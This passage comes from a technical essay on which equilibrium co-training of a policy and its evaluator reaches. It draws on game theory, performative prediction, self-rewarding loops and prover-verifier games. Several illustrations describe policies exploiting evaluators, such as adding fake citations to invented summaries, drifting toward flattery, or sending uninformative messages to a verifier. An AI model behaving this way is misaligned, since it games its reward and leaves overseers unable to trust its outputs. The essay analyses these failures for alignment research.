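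The original result still holds if the rates differ only by a constant factor. If hunters always err a thousand times less often than foragers, foraging is still selected as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero. But this result describes the limit, and actual noise has a particular size. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, three given hunters err together with probability $10^{-15}$ and seven given foragers with probability $10^{-14}$, so the hunt lasts longer. Foraging becomes more durable than the hunt only when $\varepsilon$ falls below about 0.006.

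How much a language model explores depends on its state. A policy that gives one answer a probability of 0.999 tries anything else about once in a thousand samples, while a policy that spreads its probability over several answers tries alternatives often. Bergin and Lipman also cite a result by Lawrence Blume in which the error rate in a state falls quickly with the number of visits, and many long-run outcomes are again possible. Training that makes a policy more confident in the answers it already gives may behave like this. If so, its early history would affect which equilibrium it reaches more than the depth of the basins would.

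### How long selection takes

Even when noise would eventually select one equilibrium, it may take too long to matter. In *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, Ellison (1993) compared populations in which everyone meets everyone with populations in which people meet only a few neighbors. When everyone meets everyone and the population is large, history largely determines what people do, because switching equilibria takes many simultaneous errors. By Weidenholzer's formulas, 101 people playing the stag hunt must make 25 errors at once to move from hunting to foraging, and the expected wait grows like $\varepsilon^{-25}$ as the error rate $\varepsilon$ shrinks. At an error rate of 1%, the wait is about $10^{50}$ rounds.

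If the same people are arranged in a circle and each plays only with the person on either side, one person who forages by mistake leaves both neighbors with hunting partners only half the time, less than the 75% they need. If the neighbors reconsider before that person does, they switch to foraging, then their neighbors do, and foraging spreads around the circle. The wait for this grows only like $1/\varepsilon$, however many people there are. This spread also weakens Bergin and Lipman's objection. A single error can still end the hunt, while the number of errors needed to end foraging grows with the population. In a large enough circle, foraging is therefore selected even if foragers err at rate $\varepsilon$ and hunters at rate $\varepsilon^2$.

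In *The Dynamics of Social Innovation*, Young (2010) considers a different rule, in which people choose an action with probability proportional to $e^{\beta U}$, where $U$ is the action's payoff and $\beta$ measures how reliably they choose the better action. Mistakes that lose more payoff are then rarer, which explains why error rates would vary. New conventions spread fastest at intermediate values of $\beta$, because noise keeps breaking up the new convention when $\beta$ is too low and nobody tries it when $\beta$ is too high.

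Little of this provably carries over to neural networks. A training run on a computer has finitely many states, and if its noise could take it from any state to any other, it would have a unique long-run distribution. But approaching that distribution could take vastly longer than any training run, and developers usually shrink the step size as they go, which tends to keep training in whichever basin it has reached. Neural network training also has no obvious counterpart to the population. A league with many saved policies is somewhat similar, but gradient updates change all of a network's behavior at once, unlike independent errors by separate people. By analogy, noisy training plausibly tends to leave fragile equilibria for sturdier ones, but this hasn't yet been proved.

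### Who moves first, and how fast

The order of play is another selector. Jin, Netrapalli and Jordan (2019), in *What is Local Optimality in Nonconvex-Nonconcave Minimax Optimization?*, argue that a GAN is a sequential game, with the generator as leader and the discriminator as follower. If the leader chooses $x$ to make $f$ small and the follower chooses $y$ to make it large, the leader should minimize

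$$\phi(x)=\max_y f(x,y)$$

Suppose one player chooses $x$ to minimize $f(x,y)=\sin(x+y)$ and the other chooses $y$ to maximize it. If the minimizer moves first, the maximizer can always pick a $y$ that raises $f$ to 1. If the maximizer moves first, the minimizer can always pick an $x$ that lowers $f$ to −1. If they choose simultaneously, there is no equilibrium without randomization, because one of them can always gain by changing their choice.

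Speed can have a similar effect on gradient training. In another of their examples, $f(x,y)=-x^2+5xy-y^2$, the point $(0,0)$ is a local leader–follower solution but not a Nash equilibrium. If the player who chooses $y$ learns $\gamma$ times as fast as the other, training follows

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=2x-5y,\qquad \frac{dy}{dt}=\gamma(5x-2y)$$

The eigenvalues have sum $2-2\gamma$ and product $21\gamma$, so with the same objective and starting point, training settles at $(0,0)$ if $\gamma$ is above 1 and moves away from it if $\gamma$ is below 1.

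Jin and colleagues proved a general version of this. When the follower learns much faster than the leader, the points where gradient training can stably settle are exactly the local leader–follower solutions, apart from some degenerate cases. *Optimality and Stability in Non-Convex Smooth Games* (2020) shows that, under mild continuity assumptions, local Nash equilibria are a special case of these solutions. Speeding up the follower therefore tends to add possible endpoints without removing the local equilibria. The result requires a smooth objective but not a convex one, so it applies to networks with smooth units. It characterizes the points where training can settle, but if a network has thousands of them, it doesn't determine which one training will reach.

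In the stag hunt, letting one player commit first seems to solve the problem. If the leader visibly sets off to hunt stag, the other player does best to join, so the leader earns 4 instead of 3. A leader who could compare all the options would therefore hunt stag and bring the pair to the payoff-dominant equilibrium, even though it is riskier.

A leader who learns by small steps might not find the hunting equilibrium. *Convergence of Learning Dynamics in Stackelberg Games* (2019) studies gradient rules that imitate the structure of a leader–follower game. If the follower always gives the best reply to the leader's probability $p$ of hunting, the leader earns $3(1-p)$ when $p$ is below 0.75 and $3+p$ when it is above. Below 0.75, the leader's payoff rises as $p$ falls, so the leader moves to $p=0$ and never discovers the higher payoff above 0.75. Only a quarter of random starts lead to hunting,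 which is twice the share for two equally fast learners.

In co-training, developers decide, perhaps unknowingly, which model is the follower. If they update the evaluator many times for each policy update, the evaluator is the follower. If they train the policy at length against a frozen reward model before retraining it, the policy is the follower and has time to find the best available exploit of each evaluator. Bricman's requirement that the evaluator stay ahead of the policy suggests the first arrangement, though a fast evaluator can still follow its policy into a poor basin.

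### A penalty for leaving the reference policy

The KL penalty can also select an equilibrium. Suppose both people in the stag hunt have a reference policy that hunts with probability $r$, and each pays a penalty of $\tau$ times the KL divergence from it. Person one's best choice of $p$ then satisfies

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\log\frac{r}{1-r}+\frac{4q-3}{\tau}$$

and the same holds for the other person with $p$ and $q$ exchanged. If $\tau$ is above 1, each person's response changes by less than the other's choice did, so repeated responses converge and there is exactly one equilibrium.

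The penalty removes the ambiguity, but whoever picks the reference determines where that equilibrium is. With $\tau=2$ and a reference that hunts half the time, both people hunt with probability 0.28. With a reference that hunts 90% of the time, they hunt with probability 0.93. If developers then relax the penalty gradually, the pair moves to full hunting if the reference hunts more than 75% of the time, and to full foraging if it hunts less than that.

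When the reference is uniform, economists call this a logit quantal response equilibrium, in which players choose better actions more often but not always. Young's rule uses the same formula, with $\beta=1/\tau$. In this game, a uniform reference leads to foraging, because foraging is the better reply to someone who chooses at random.

Alignment researchers use the same penalty in games between two policies, such as Nash learning from human feedback (Rémi Munos and colleagues). *COMAL* (Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues, 2024) shows that with a KL penalty this game has a single equilibrium and that a standard algorithm approaches it exponentially fast. But this equilibrium no longer guarantees a win rate of at least 50% against every rival policy.

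The KL penalty can make the equilibrium policy considerably worse. Suppose people prefer answer A to answer B 60% of the time, so the unpenalized equilibrium is always to give A. With a penalty weight of $\tau=0.1$, the penalized equilibrium multiplies the reference policy's odds of giving A by $e$, or about 2.7. If the reference gives A 10% of the time, the trained policy gives it 23% of the time and wins 42% of comparisons with a policy that always gives A. Repeatedly updating the reference, as COMAL does, restores the unpenalized equilibrium's guarantee of winning at least half of comparisons against any policy. The KL penalty is convex in a policy's probabilities but generally not in a network's parameters, so training a network could have several resting points even when the penalized game has one equilibrium.

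In co-training, developers commonly penalize the policy but not the evaluator, and a one-sided penalty can leave more than one equilibrium. In the earlier stag hunt, with $\tau=2$ and a reference that hunts 90% of the time, penalizing only one player still leaves two equilibria in which the unpenalized player plays a pure strategy. If the unpenalized player hunts, the penalized player hunts with probability 0.94, which makes hunting worthwhile for the unpenalized player. If the unpenalized player forages, the penalized player hunts with probability 0.67, below the 0.75 needed to make hunting worthwhile, so foraging is also stable. Raising $\tau$ to 3 removes the foraging equilibrium, but it also keeps the penalized player's probability of hunting between 0.77 and 0.93, whatever the other player does.

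## Theorems: when repeated retraining has a single endpoint

Each round of co-training, including the policy update, turns one evaluator into another. Call this map $G$, so that co-training applies $G$ repeatedly. The map is a contraction if it always shrinks the distance between two evaluators to at most some fixed fraction of what it was. Under mild conditions, applying a contraction repeatedly leads to the same endpoint from every starting evaluator.

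### When the data respond weakly

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, looked for contractions among models that change the data they will later learn from. A bank that predicts a default, for instance, may charge a higher interest rate and so make the default more likely. If $D(\theta)$ is the distribution of data that appears once a model with parameters $\theta$ is in use, and $\ell$ is the loss, retraining follows

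$$\theta_{t+1}=\arg\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_t)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

A model is called performatively stable if this step leaves it unchanged. In co-training, $\theta$ would be the evaluator's parameters and $D(\theta)$ the outputs of a policy trained against that evaluator, along with the seed.

The strength of the response is measured by $\varepsilon$. The map $D$ is $\varepsilon$-sensitive if

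$$W_1(D(\theta),D(\theta'))\le\varepsilon\,\|\theta-\theta'\|$$

for every pair of models, where $W_1$ is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other. Suppose also that the loss curves upward at a rate of at least $\gamma$ in every direction, and that its gradient changes at a rate of at most $\beta$ as the model or the data change. Perdomo and colleagues proved that each retraining then multiplies the distance between two models by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. If this factor is below 1, there is exactly one stable model and retraining approaches it exponentially fast. With a factor of 0.5, ten rounds remove 99.9% of the initial distance.

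A trained policy tends to respond strongly to changes in the evaluator. Suppose a policy chooses between two answers and the evaluator scores the first one higher by $d$. Without a penalty, the best policy switches completely from one answer to the other as $d$ crosses zero, so no finite $\varepsilon$ bounds the response. With a KL penalty of weight $\tau$ and a reference policy that gives each answer half the time, the probability of the first answer is $1/(1+e^{-d/\tau})$, which changes by at most $1/(4\tau)$ per unit of $d$ (0.25 for $\tau=1$ and 2.5 for $\tau=0.1$). A strong enough penalty can therefore make the evaluator's retraining a contraction, at least for losses with the required curvature, which neural network losses generally lack.

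When a condition fails, retraining may never settle. In an example adapted from Perdomo and colleagues, the evaluator has one parameter, its estimate of how often a summary with citations is accurate. If the estimate is above one half, the policy adds fake citations to everything it invents, and no cited summary is accurate. If the estimate is one half or less, the policy gains nothing by faking citations, and every cited summary is accurate. No estimate is stable, and retraining on the latest outputs moves it between 0 and 1 forever.

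A better algorithm would not generally solve this. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved that once $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ is slightly above 1, finding a stable model to a precision matching that excess is as hard in the worst case as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game. This holds even when the loss is quadratic and the data respond linearly to the model.

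In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) avoid the problem by randomizing over past models. In the citation example, an evaluator that starts at 0 and retrains on all past outputs moves to 1, then 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5 and so on towards 1/2. They prove that if a learner's total loss stays close to that of the best fixed model in hindsight, a random draw from its past versions is nearly stable, however the data respond. The result extends to several learners that affect one another's data. But it does not guarantee a single endpoint, because if two different models are each stable, the theorem allows either.

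A stable model also isn't necessarily the best one. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose bias depends on a visible feature and on the model's own prediction. In one case, when the feature is present, the model predicts heads with probability $0.5+\theta$ and the coin lands heads with probability $0.7+0.25\theta$. Retraining settles at $\theta=0.27$, where the prediction of 77% is correct. The squared error is lowest at $\theta=0.4$, where the model predicts 90% and the true figure is 80%. The exaggerated prediction makes the coin more predictable, which reduces the squared error by more than the exaggeration adds. The stable and best models are close together when predictions affect outcomes only weakly, but neither has to be what people wanted. For example, an evaluator could be stable because it correctly describes the outputs of a policy that it has pushed towards flattery.

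### When the start decides

The following loop is invented for illustration and does not describe any real training run. Let $x$ be the evaluator's lean between two readings of the seed, with 1 for accuracy and −1 for believability. Each round, the policy's outputs reinforce the existing lean, as they might if developers added highly rated outputs to the positive examples, while the seed pulls towards accuracy with strength $h$:

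$$x_{t+1}=\tanh(2x_t+h)$$

The function $\tanh$ keeps the result between −1 and 1.

| Pull of the seed, $h$ | Stable endpoints | Starts that lead to the negative endpoint |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9575 and −0.9575 | below 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.973 and −0.930 | below −0.203 |
| 0.6 | 0.989 | none |

When $h=0$, the seed fits both readings equally well, and the starting point alone determines the endpoint. When $h=0.2$, the pull favors accuracy in every round, but a start drawn at random between −1 and 1 still ends at believability 40% of the time. The believability endpoint disappears only when $h$ exceeds about 0.533.

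Above that value, the loop can still appear to have settled in the wrong place. With $h=0.55$ and $x$ starting at −1, $x$ is −0.72 after ten rounds and is changing by less than 0.01 per round. It becomes positive only in round 26. Developers who stopped after ten rounds would have an evaluator that rewards believability, even though the only endpoint is close to 1.

The loop has two endpoints because its feedback is too strong for the update to be a contraction. Near the middle, a small difference in $x$ doubles each round. If the feedback coefficient were 0.8 instead of 2, each value of $h$ would give exactly one endpoint, which for $h=0.2$ would be $x=0.58$.

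### Weak signals that persist

Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, reaches a more hopeful conclusion about strong feedback. In Hardt's basic model, the outcome is a fixed signal $f^*$ with weight $\alpha$ plus the model's own last prediction with weight $\beta$. If developers penalize large predictions with weight $\delta$, retraining gives

$$f_{t+1}=\frac{\alpha f^*+\beta f_t}{1+\delta}$$

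When $\delta$ is large enough, this loop converges to a multiple of $f^*$ from any start, however small $\alpha$ is. For example, iterating $x\mapsto(2x+0.2)/3$ from −1 converges to 0.2, which is on the side the signal pushes toward. The penalty makes the loop a contraction because it shrinks the difference between any two states, whereas $\tanh$ only caps the lean.

Hardt also proved that a model can converge to the direction of $f^*$ under strong feedback if developers rescale it to a fixed length after each round, so that only its direction matters, and if it doesn't start in exactly the opposite direction. Each round multiplies the tangent of half its angle to $f^*$ by at most $\beta/(\alpha+\beta)$. If a recommender's data are 90% determined by its own rankings and 10% by quality, a model that starts at right angles to quality comes within about 11 degrees of it in 22 rounds. Rescaling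 would not fix the two-reading loop, because a model with many dimensions can turn gradually, but in one dimension there are only two directions and every wrong start points exactly the opposite way.

However, this rescaling result assumes that feedback is equally strong in every direction, or at least not too strong in directions other than the signal's. Suppose the signal is accuracy with weight 0.1, and the loop reinforces accuracy with strength 0.9 but smoothness with strength 1.2. A start that leans even slightly towards smoothness then ends about 70 degrees away from accuracy. Evaluators may well find smoothness easier to recognize and so reinforce it more. The theorem also requires a signal that distinguishes accuracy from believability, and Shimi objects that the seed may lack such a signal.

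### Chains that forget their seed

In iterated learning, the first learner studies a seed dataset and produces new data, the second learner studies those data and produces more, and so on. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, analyzed learners who start with a prior probability for each hypothesis, update it by Bayes' rule, and draw a hypothesis at random from the updated distribution. They proved that, whatever the seed, the probability that a learner holds a given hypothesis approaches that hypothesis's prior probability as the chain grows. The seed's influence fades because only the first learner studies it, while every learner uses the prior.

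Suppose the learners' prior assigns 30% probability to the accuracy standard and 70% to the believability standard. Each learner sees one graded summary on which the two standards disagree, and one grade in ten is wrong. If the first learner is certain of accuracy, the second holds that standard with probability 72%, the third with 55%, and the eleventh with 30%. A lower error rate slows the decline, but the probability still converges to 30%. If the grades were never wrong, every learner would adopt the first learner's standard. The theorem excludes this case by requiring that the chain can reach any hypothesis from any other.

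Learners that always pick the most probable hypothesis behave differently. In this example they end up divided equally between the two standards, because each follows the grade it sees. If the prior for accuracy were 5%, they would all ignore the grade and choose believability. Fitting a neural network resembles picking the best hypothesis at least as much as drawing one at random. *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) also describes neural networks as far from ideal Bayesian learners. "Training ends at the prior" is therefore only a rough guide to what a network would do.

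There is some evidence that language models forget in a similar way. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained 7-billion-parameter models on text from the previous generation for ten generations, restarting from the same base model each time. They measured compositionality, the degree to which sentences with similar meanings have similar structures. One chain began with ordinary text and another with artificially regular text that scored 0.52. The chains ended at 0.31 and 0.33, with little left of the large initial difference in compositionality. However, restarting from the base model brings its biases into every generation by design, and texts with similar compositionality can still differ in many other ways.

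The seed should keep more of its influence in oversight leagues, because they keep it among the positive examples. A chain like Griffiths and Kalish's is closer to training the first evaluator on the seed and then relying on model-generated data.

### Keeping real data in the loop

With unlimited data and a perfect fit, a model trained only on its own outputs would not change. In practice, the model gets worse because sampling error and imperfect fits add up over the rounds. Hardt calculates how quickly real data would correct a model that starts with the wrong distribution. If a fraction $\lambda$ of each round's data comes from the latest model and the rest is real, the gap between the model's distribution and the real one is multiplied by $\lambda$ each round. With 10% real data, 35% of the gap remains after ten rounds.

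Correction is much slower when developers keep all the old synthetic data as well. If each round adds one real item for every nine generated ones, the gap after $t$ rounds is roughly proportional to $t^{-0.1}$, so halving the gap takes about a thousand times as many rounds.

These calculations assume a steady supply of new real data. A fixed set can be enough to keep a good model in place, according to *On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models* (2023). If $\lambda$ is now the weight of synthetic data relative to real data, retraining is stable near the model that real data alone would produce when

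$$\lambda\left(1+\frac{L\varepsilon}{\alpha}\right)<\frac12$$

Here $\varepsilon$ measures how far that model is from the real distribution, and $L$ and $\alpha$ describe the smoothness and curvature of the training objective. Even with a perfect first model, the condition requires more than twice as much weight on real data as on synthetic data. To meet it, a league with fifty seed summaries and thousands of policy outputs would have to weight each seed summary much more heavily than each policy output.

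Researchers disagree about how well mixing in original data prevents collapse. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that performance holds up if synthetic data accumulate alongside the original data, but not if they replace it. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a later result in which collapse persists despite mixing. Part of the disagreement may be over the definition of "collapse", since some researchers use the term only when the error grows without limit.

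This kind of stability has limited value for an underdetermined seed, because it keeps the loop near the model that the seed and the training method would have produced anyway. If that model rewards believability, replaying the same fifty summaries will help keep the loop near a model that does so.

### Filtering by a reward

Many loops train only on outputs that a person or an evaluator has selected. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) shows that such filtering optimizes the preference behind the selection, even though no training step explicitly maximizes it. Small differences in what the filter keeps compound over rounds. Suppose it keeps 90% of accurate summaries and 85% of fluent but false ones, and the model starts by producing equal numbers of each. One round barely changes the balance, but after 40 rounds accurate summaries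 outnumber false ones by almost ten to one. If the filter instead kept 95% of the false summaries, they would outnumber accurate ones by nearly nine to one.

*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) shows the drift on CIFAR-10, where a model retrained on preferred images produced more and more airplanes, the most preferred of the ten classes. When an adversary tampered with the selection, adding a limited amount of real data did not protect the model.

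With a fixed filter, the loop's endpoint is also fixed, but in co-training the evaluator changes with the policy. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) studies a similar case, in which users' preferences shift in response to the model's output. This changes the equilibria and adds a risk that the preferences themselves will drift. The paper treats the choice and amount of reference data mixed in as a way to steer the loop to a chosen equilibrium.

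### Models that reward themselves

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, analyze a loop in which one language model is both policy and evaluator. The reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability that the model already gives it:

$$r_t(y\mid x)=\log\pi_t(y\mid x)$$

In each round, the model generates pairs of answers, scores them this way, and trains towards higher rewards with a penalty for moving away from its previous version. The process uses no outside information after the start.

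The analysis follows a quantity called the policy condition number,

$$\kappa_t=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_t(y_t^*(x)\mid x)}\right]$$

where $y_t^*(x)$ is the model's own most likely answer to the prompt $x$. If the model gives its favorite answer half the time on every prompt, $\kappa$ is 2, and if it is always certain, $\kappa$ is 1. Fu and colleagues derive the bound

$$\kappa_T\le U+q^T(\kappa_0-U)$$

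where $U$ is a level that does not depend on the start and $q$ is roughly $1/(1+\sqrt{nc})$. Here $n$ is the number of samples per round, and $c$ is the lowest probability that the model gives its favorite answer on any prompt in any round. With 10,000 samples and $c=0.01$, $q$ is about 1/11, so the influence of $\kappa_0$ disappears within a few rounds. They conclude that the process "robustly overcomes poor initialization".

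The theorem assumes that the set of available models includes the ideal result of each update, that the penalty is weak, and that both $c$ and the gap between the favorite answer and the runner-up stay above zero throughout. The assumption about $c$ is hard to satisfy for long answers. A model that gives its preferred token a probability of 0.9 at each of 100 steps gives the whole answer a probability of about 0.00003.

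It also makes the result weaker than it sounds. Their final bound on the share of prompts where the model remains unsure of its favorite is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt c}+\frac{\sqrt{\kappa_0}}{(1+\sqrt{nc})^{(T-1)/2}}$$

Since $c$ also covers the starting model, $\kappa_0$ cannot exceed $1/c$. The second term is therefore never larger than the first, so further rounds, however many, can at most halve the single-round bound.

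More importantly, the "optimal response" in the theorem is whatever the model currently considers most likely, and the proof never compares it with the truth. If the penalty has weight 1 and the updates are exact, each round squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1:

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | $\kappa$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 2 |
| After one round | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 1.52 |
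| After two rounds | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 1.16 |

The model ends up certain of whichever answer it initially gave the highest probability, whether or not that answer is correct. A model that started with probability 0.3 on A and 0.5 on B would have the same values of $\kappa$ in every round and would end up certain of B. So $\kappa$ contracts but the policy does not, and each answer has its own basin of attraction.

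This can still raise accuracy. Suppose a model gives its most likely answer half the time, and that answer is right on 70% of prompts. On the other 30%, the model gives the right answer three times in ten. Its accuracy starts at 44% and rises to 70% as it comes to always give its most likely answer. But it then never gives the right answer on the remaining prompts, and more rounds won't help. Loops that depend on a model's own judgment have also collapsed in experiments.

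Outside information can change the outcome if it is strong enough. Suppose B is the right answer in the table, and a checker adds a bonus of $b$ to its reward in every round. If $\ell$ is the logarithm of B's odds against A, each exact update gives

$$\ell_{t+1}=2\ell_t+b$$

which is the expression inside the $\tanh$ in the two-reading loop. B wins if $\ell$ starts above $-b$. Here it starts at $\log 0.6$, or −0.51, so a bonus of 0.6 makes the model switch to B and a bonus of 0.4 does not. If the model had started with odds of a thousand to one against B, the bonus would have to exceed 6.9.

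## Experiments in small games and fully enumerable worlds

For neural networks, nobody can work out by hand how strong a checker's bonus must be to change where training ends. But if a game is small enough, researchers can train many times, with and without outside information, and count how many runs end at each point.

### Learning which side of the road to drive on

Lerer and Peysakhovich (2019), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, tested whether a handful of examples can decide between equilibria. They consider a newcomer that trains in simulation alongside other learners and then joins a group with settled habits, such as driving on the left. This kind of training, called self-play, rewards the newcomer only for getting along with its training partners, who may all have learned to drive on the right. The newcomer also gets a few records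 of the group, each pairing a situation $s$ with the action $a$ that a member took. In observationally augmented self-play, each network's updates increase

$$R(\pi)+\lambda\sum_{(s,a)\in\mathcal D}\log\pi(a\mid s)$$

where $R$ is the expected reward with the current training partners, $\mathcal D$ is the set of records, and $\lambda$, which they set to 1, is the weight on imitation.

Their theorem covers a simpler procedure, in which two players take turns switching to their best reply and the records affect only the starting policy. Suppose a road has three stretches, and each driver's best reply is to drive the whole road on the side the other driver uses for most of it. Of the eight possible starting policies, four lead to driving on the right. If a record shows someone keeping right on the first stretch, and we overwrite the starting policy to match, six of the eight lead there. With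 a second record, from another stretch, all eight do. In general, records from an equilibrium never shrink its basin of attraction, and at least one possible record enlarges it.

The theorem requires that best replies always converge and that no player randomizes at equilibrium. It also requires "strategic complements", meaning that when one player moves closer to an equilibrium, the other's best reply does too. Matching pennies fails these conditions because its best replies cycle forever. A contest between a policy and an evaluator can easily resemble matching pennies.

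Imitation that continues throughout training can also create new equilibria. Suppose five players each choose A or B and earn a point for every other player who makes the same choice. If one must always choose A, the other four can settle on B. Lerer and Peysakhovich kept the imitation term on throughout their experiments anyway, apparently without problems.

In their traffic game, ten cars cross a grid, each seeing only its own goal and the cars nearby. A car earns 1 point for reaching its goal and loses 5 for hitting another car. Over 20 runs of plain self-play, some groups learned to drive on the left and others on the right, and a car from one kind of group did badly in the other. Twenty records, two for each car, were enough to get a newcomer to drive on the same side as its future group. Imitating those records without self-play did not produce a competent driver.

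The second game has a speaker, who knows which of three landmarks is the goal, and a listener, who has to go there. The speaker can send one of 20 symbols, so there are at least $20\times19\times18=6{,}840$ ways to assign a different symbol to each landmark. Speakers and listeners from separate runs could not understand each other. A new speaker could learn the group's language by imitation alone, because it only has to learn one symbol for each landmark. A listener also has to learn to move around, and imitation alone failed badly with fewer than about a thousand records. Adding self-play considerably reduced the number of records needed.

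The third game is a stag hunt on an 8-by-8 grid. A plant is worth 1 to whoever steps on it, and the stag is worth 5 to each player if both step on it at the same moment. No run of ordinary self-play found joint hunting, so Lerer and Peysakhovich had to train hunters under altered rewards and record their play. In the altered game, plants were worth nothing and reaching the stag alone earned a small bonus. New agents trained under the original rewards often learned to hunt when given a moderate number of these records. This is the most impressive of the three results because the data led training to an equilibrium that ordinary self-play never reached.

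Basins of attraction can differ greatly in size even when the equilibria have equal rewards. *ConventionPlay* (2026) describes a matrix game with four equally rewarded conventions that span 1, 1, 2 and 6 compatible actions. Self-play mostly converged to the six-action convention. If two players succeed whenever both choose actions from the same convention, 36 of the 42 successful action pairs belong to that one, so players who explore at random will usually find it first.

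### What the examples have to contain

Small seeds work well in these games partly because a single record can rule out a rival convention. A car driving on the left is inconsistent with a convention of driving on the right, whereas an accurate, smoothly written summary is consistent with both the accuracy evaluator and the believability evaluator. The records also come from a group that is already in equilibrium, and they can cover every player. A seed of human summaries doesn't come from any known equilibrium between a policy and an evaluator, and it contains no evaluator outputs, such as low scores for bad summaries. The players in these games also all want to coordinate, and Lerer and Peysakhovich leave games with partly conflicting interests to future work.

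Tucker, Zhou and Shah (2020), in *Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions*, came closer to co-training by adding a discriminator. It learns to distinguish a fixed set of the group's outputs from the newcomer's, without access to the situations that produced the group's outputs. In the language game, such a discriminator could teach a new speaker which three symbols the group uses. That would reduce the 6,840 possible languages to 6, but more symbols without their landmarks could not show which one means "red". One record of a symbol with its landmark would leave two languages, and a record for a second landmark would leave one.

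Their experiments followed this pattern. In a navigation task with 4,096 unpaired messages, the discriminator could not resolve the ambiguity when the newcomer had at most one paired example, but it helped significantly when the newcomer had two to four. In another test, a network learned to compress images of handwritten digits into codes that another network could read. The discriminator alone gave the codes the right overall arrangement but matched them to the wrong digits, and adding eight paired examples corrected this. Similarly, a policy could satisfy an evaluator that sees summaries without their articles by writing excellent summaries of the wrong articles.

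A very small seed can do harm. If the discriminator's fixed set contains only one output, the discriminator pushes the newcomer to produce that output everywhere. Tucker and colleagues ran into a milder version of this problem early on and fixed it by using a larger set and giving the discriminator less weight. They consider the problem easy to detect, because the newcomer fools the discriminator while its task score falls. That check would not be available in an oversight league, which would have no separate task score.

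More recent work on driving suggests that small amounts of human data still help at a much larger scale. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, gave simulated cars the equivalent of about 60 years of self-play and penalized them for departing from a frozen model of human driving. They then tested each policy among replayed recordings of human drivers:

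| Human driving data | At-fault collisions | Driving off the road |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% |

Some of the avoided collisions may be due to slower driving rather than a better choice of equilibrium. The plain reward favors arriving early, and cars without human data finished in 38 time steps on average, compared with 64 for those with it. The recorded drivers also cannot react to the car under test.

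### Provers and verifiers

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) studies a game between a verifier and a more capable prover. The verifier earns a reward for answering a yes-or-no question correctly. The prover sends it a message and earns a reward when the verifier says yes, whatever the truth. The two therefore cooperate when the correct answer is yes and compete when it is no. A verifier is useful if some prover can convince it of every true yes and no prover can convince it of a false one.

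Whether training should lead to a useful verifier depends on who commits to a strategy first and on when the question is revealed:

| First to commit | Question revealed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier | After the verifier commits | Every equilibrium has a useful verifier |
| Both at once | After both commit | A useful verifier is an equilibrium, but so is one that ignores the prover |
| Prover | After both commit | The prover does best to send uninformative messages |
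| Any order | Before the verifier commits | The verifier can hard-code the answer to that one question |

In the smallest version of the game, the prover can send a proof of yes only when the answer is yes, a proof of no only when it is no, and a blank message at any time. Suppose yes and no are equally common and the prover starts by sending proofs half the time in both cases. The verifier's best reply is to believe the proofs and say yes to half of the blanks. The prover then gains by proving every yes and sending a blank for every no. Once it proves 90% of the yes cases and none of the no cases, only one blank in eleven comes from a yes case, so the verifier has learned to distrust blanks. This gives the prover even more reason to prove the remaining yes cases.

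Anil and colleagues proved that gradient training converges to this useful protocol if the prover initially sends every available message at least occasionally. If the prover never sent a proof of yes, the verifier would have no data on what such a proof means. The result also assumes that the verifier learns much faster than the prover.

If the prover instead takes the verifier's reaction into account, it ends up sending only blanks. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the verifier says yes. With only blanks, this is $\log 2$, or 0.69, on every question. With honest proofs, the loss is close to zero when the answer is yes but very large when the answer is no, because the verifier is then nearly certain to say no. This result depends on the logarithm. A prover that maximized the probability of a yes would do equally well with blanks or honest proofs, since a well-calibrated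 verifier says yes half the time on average in either case.

So a slow prover and a prover that anticipates its verifier can reach opposite outcomes. Jin and colleagues' theorem, in which a much faster learner acts as the follower, applies to zero-sum games, and this game is not zero-sum. In Bricman's "future exploitation", the evaluator anticipates instead, which is closer to the favorable order in the first row of the table.

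In the main experiment, each 10-by-10 image contained a red or blue plus sign, and the verifier could look at only part of the image. The prover learned to send the location of the plus when it had the color the prover was arguing for, and otherwise the location of the most convincing patch. To test the verifier, Anil and colleagues froze it, kept training the prover, and then optimized the messages directly. The verifier still accepted every true claim and rejected at least 99% of the false ones. A verifier that had trained with a fully cooperative prover rejected none of the false claims.

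But they report the best of four random starts, and they chose the checkpoint by its performance under this kind of attack. The experiment therefore shows that training can reach a useful verifier, but not how often it does. They also found that updating the verifier several times per prover update and teaching the prover the task beforehand helped, since both made the verifier less likely to ignore the prover early on. Training the prover on the task until it stopped improving made the results worse.

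### Later versions with language models

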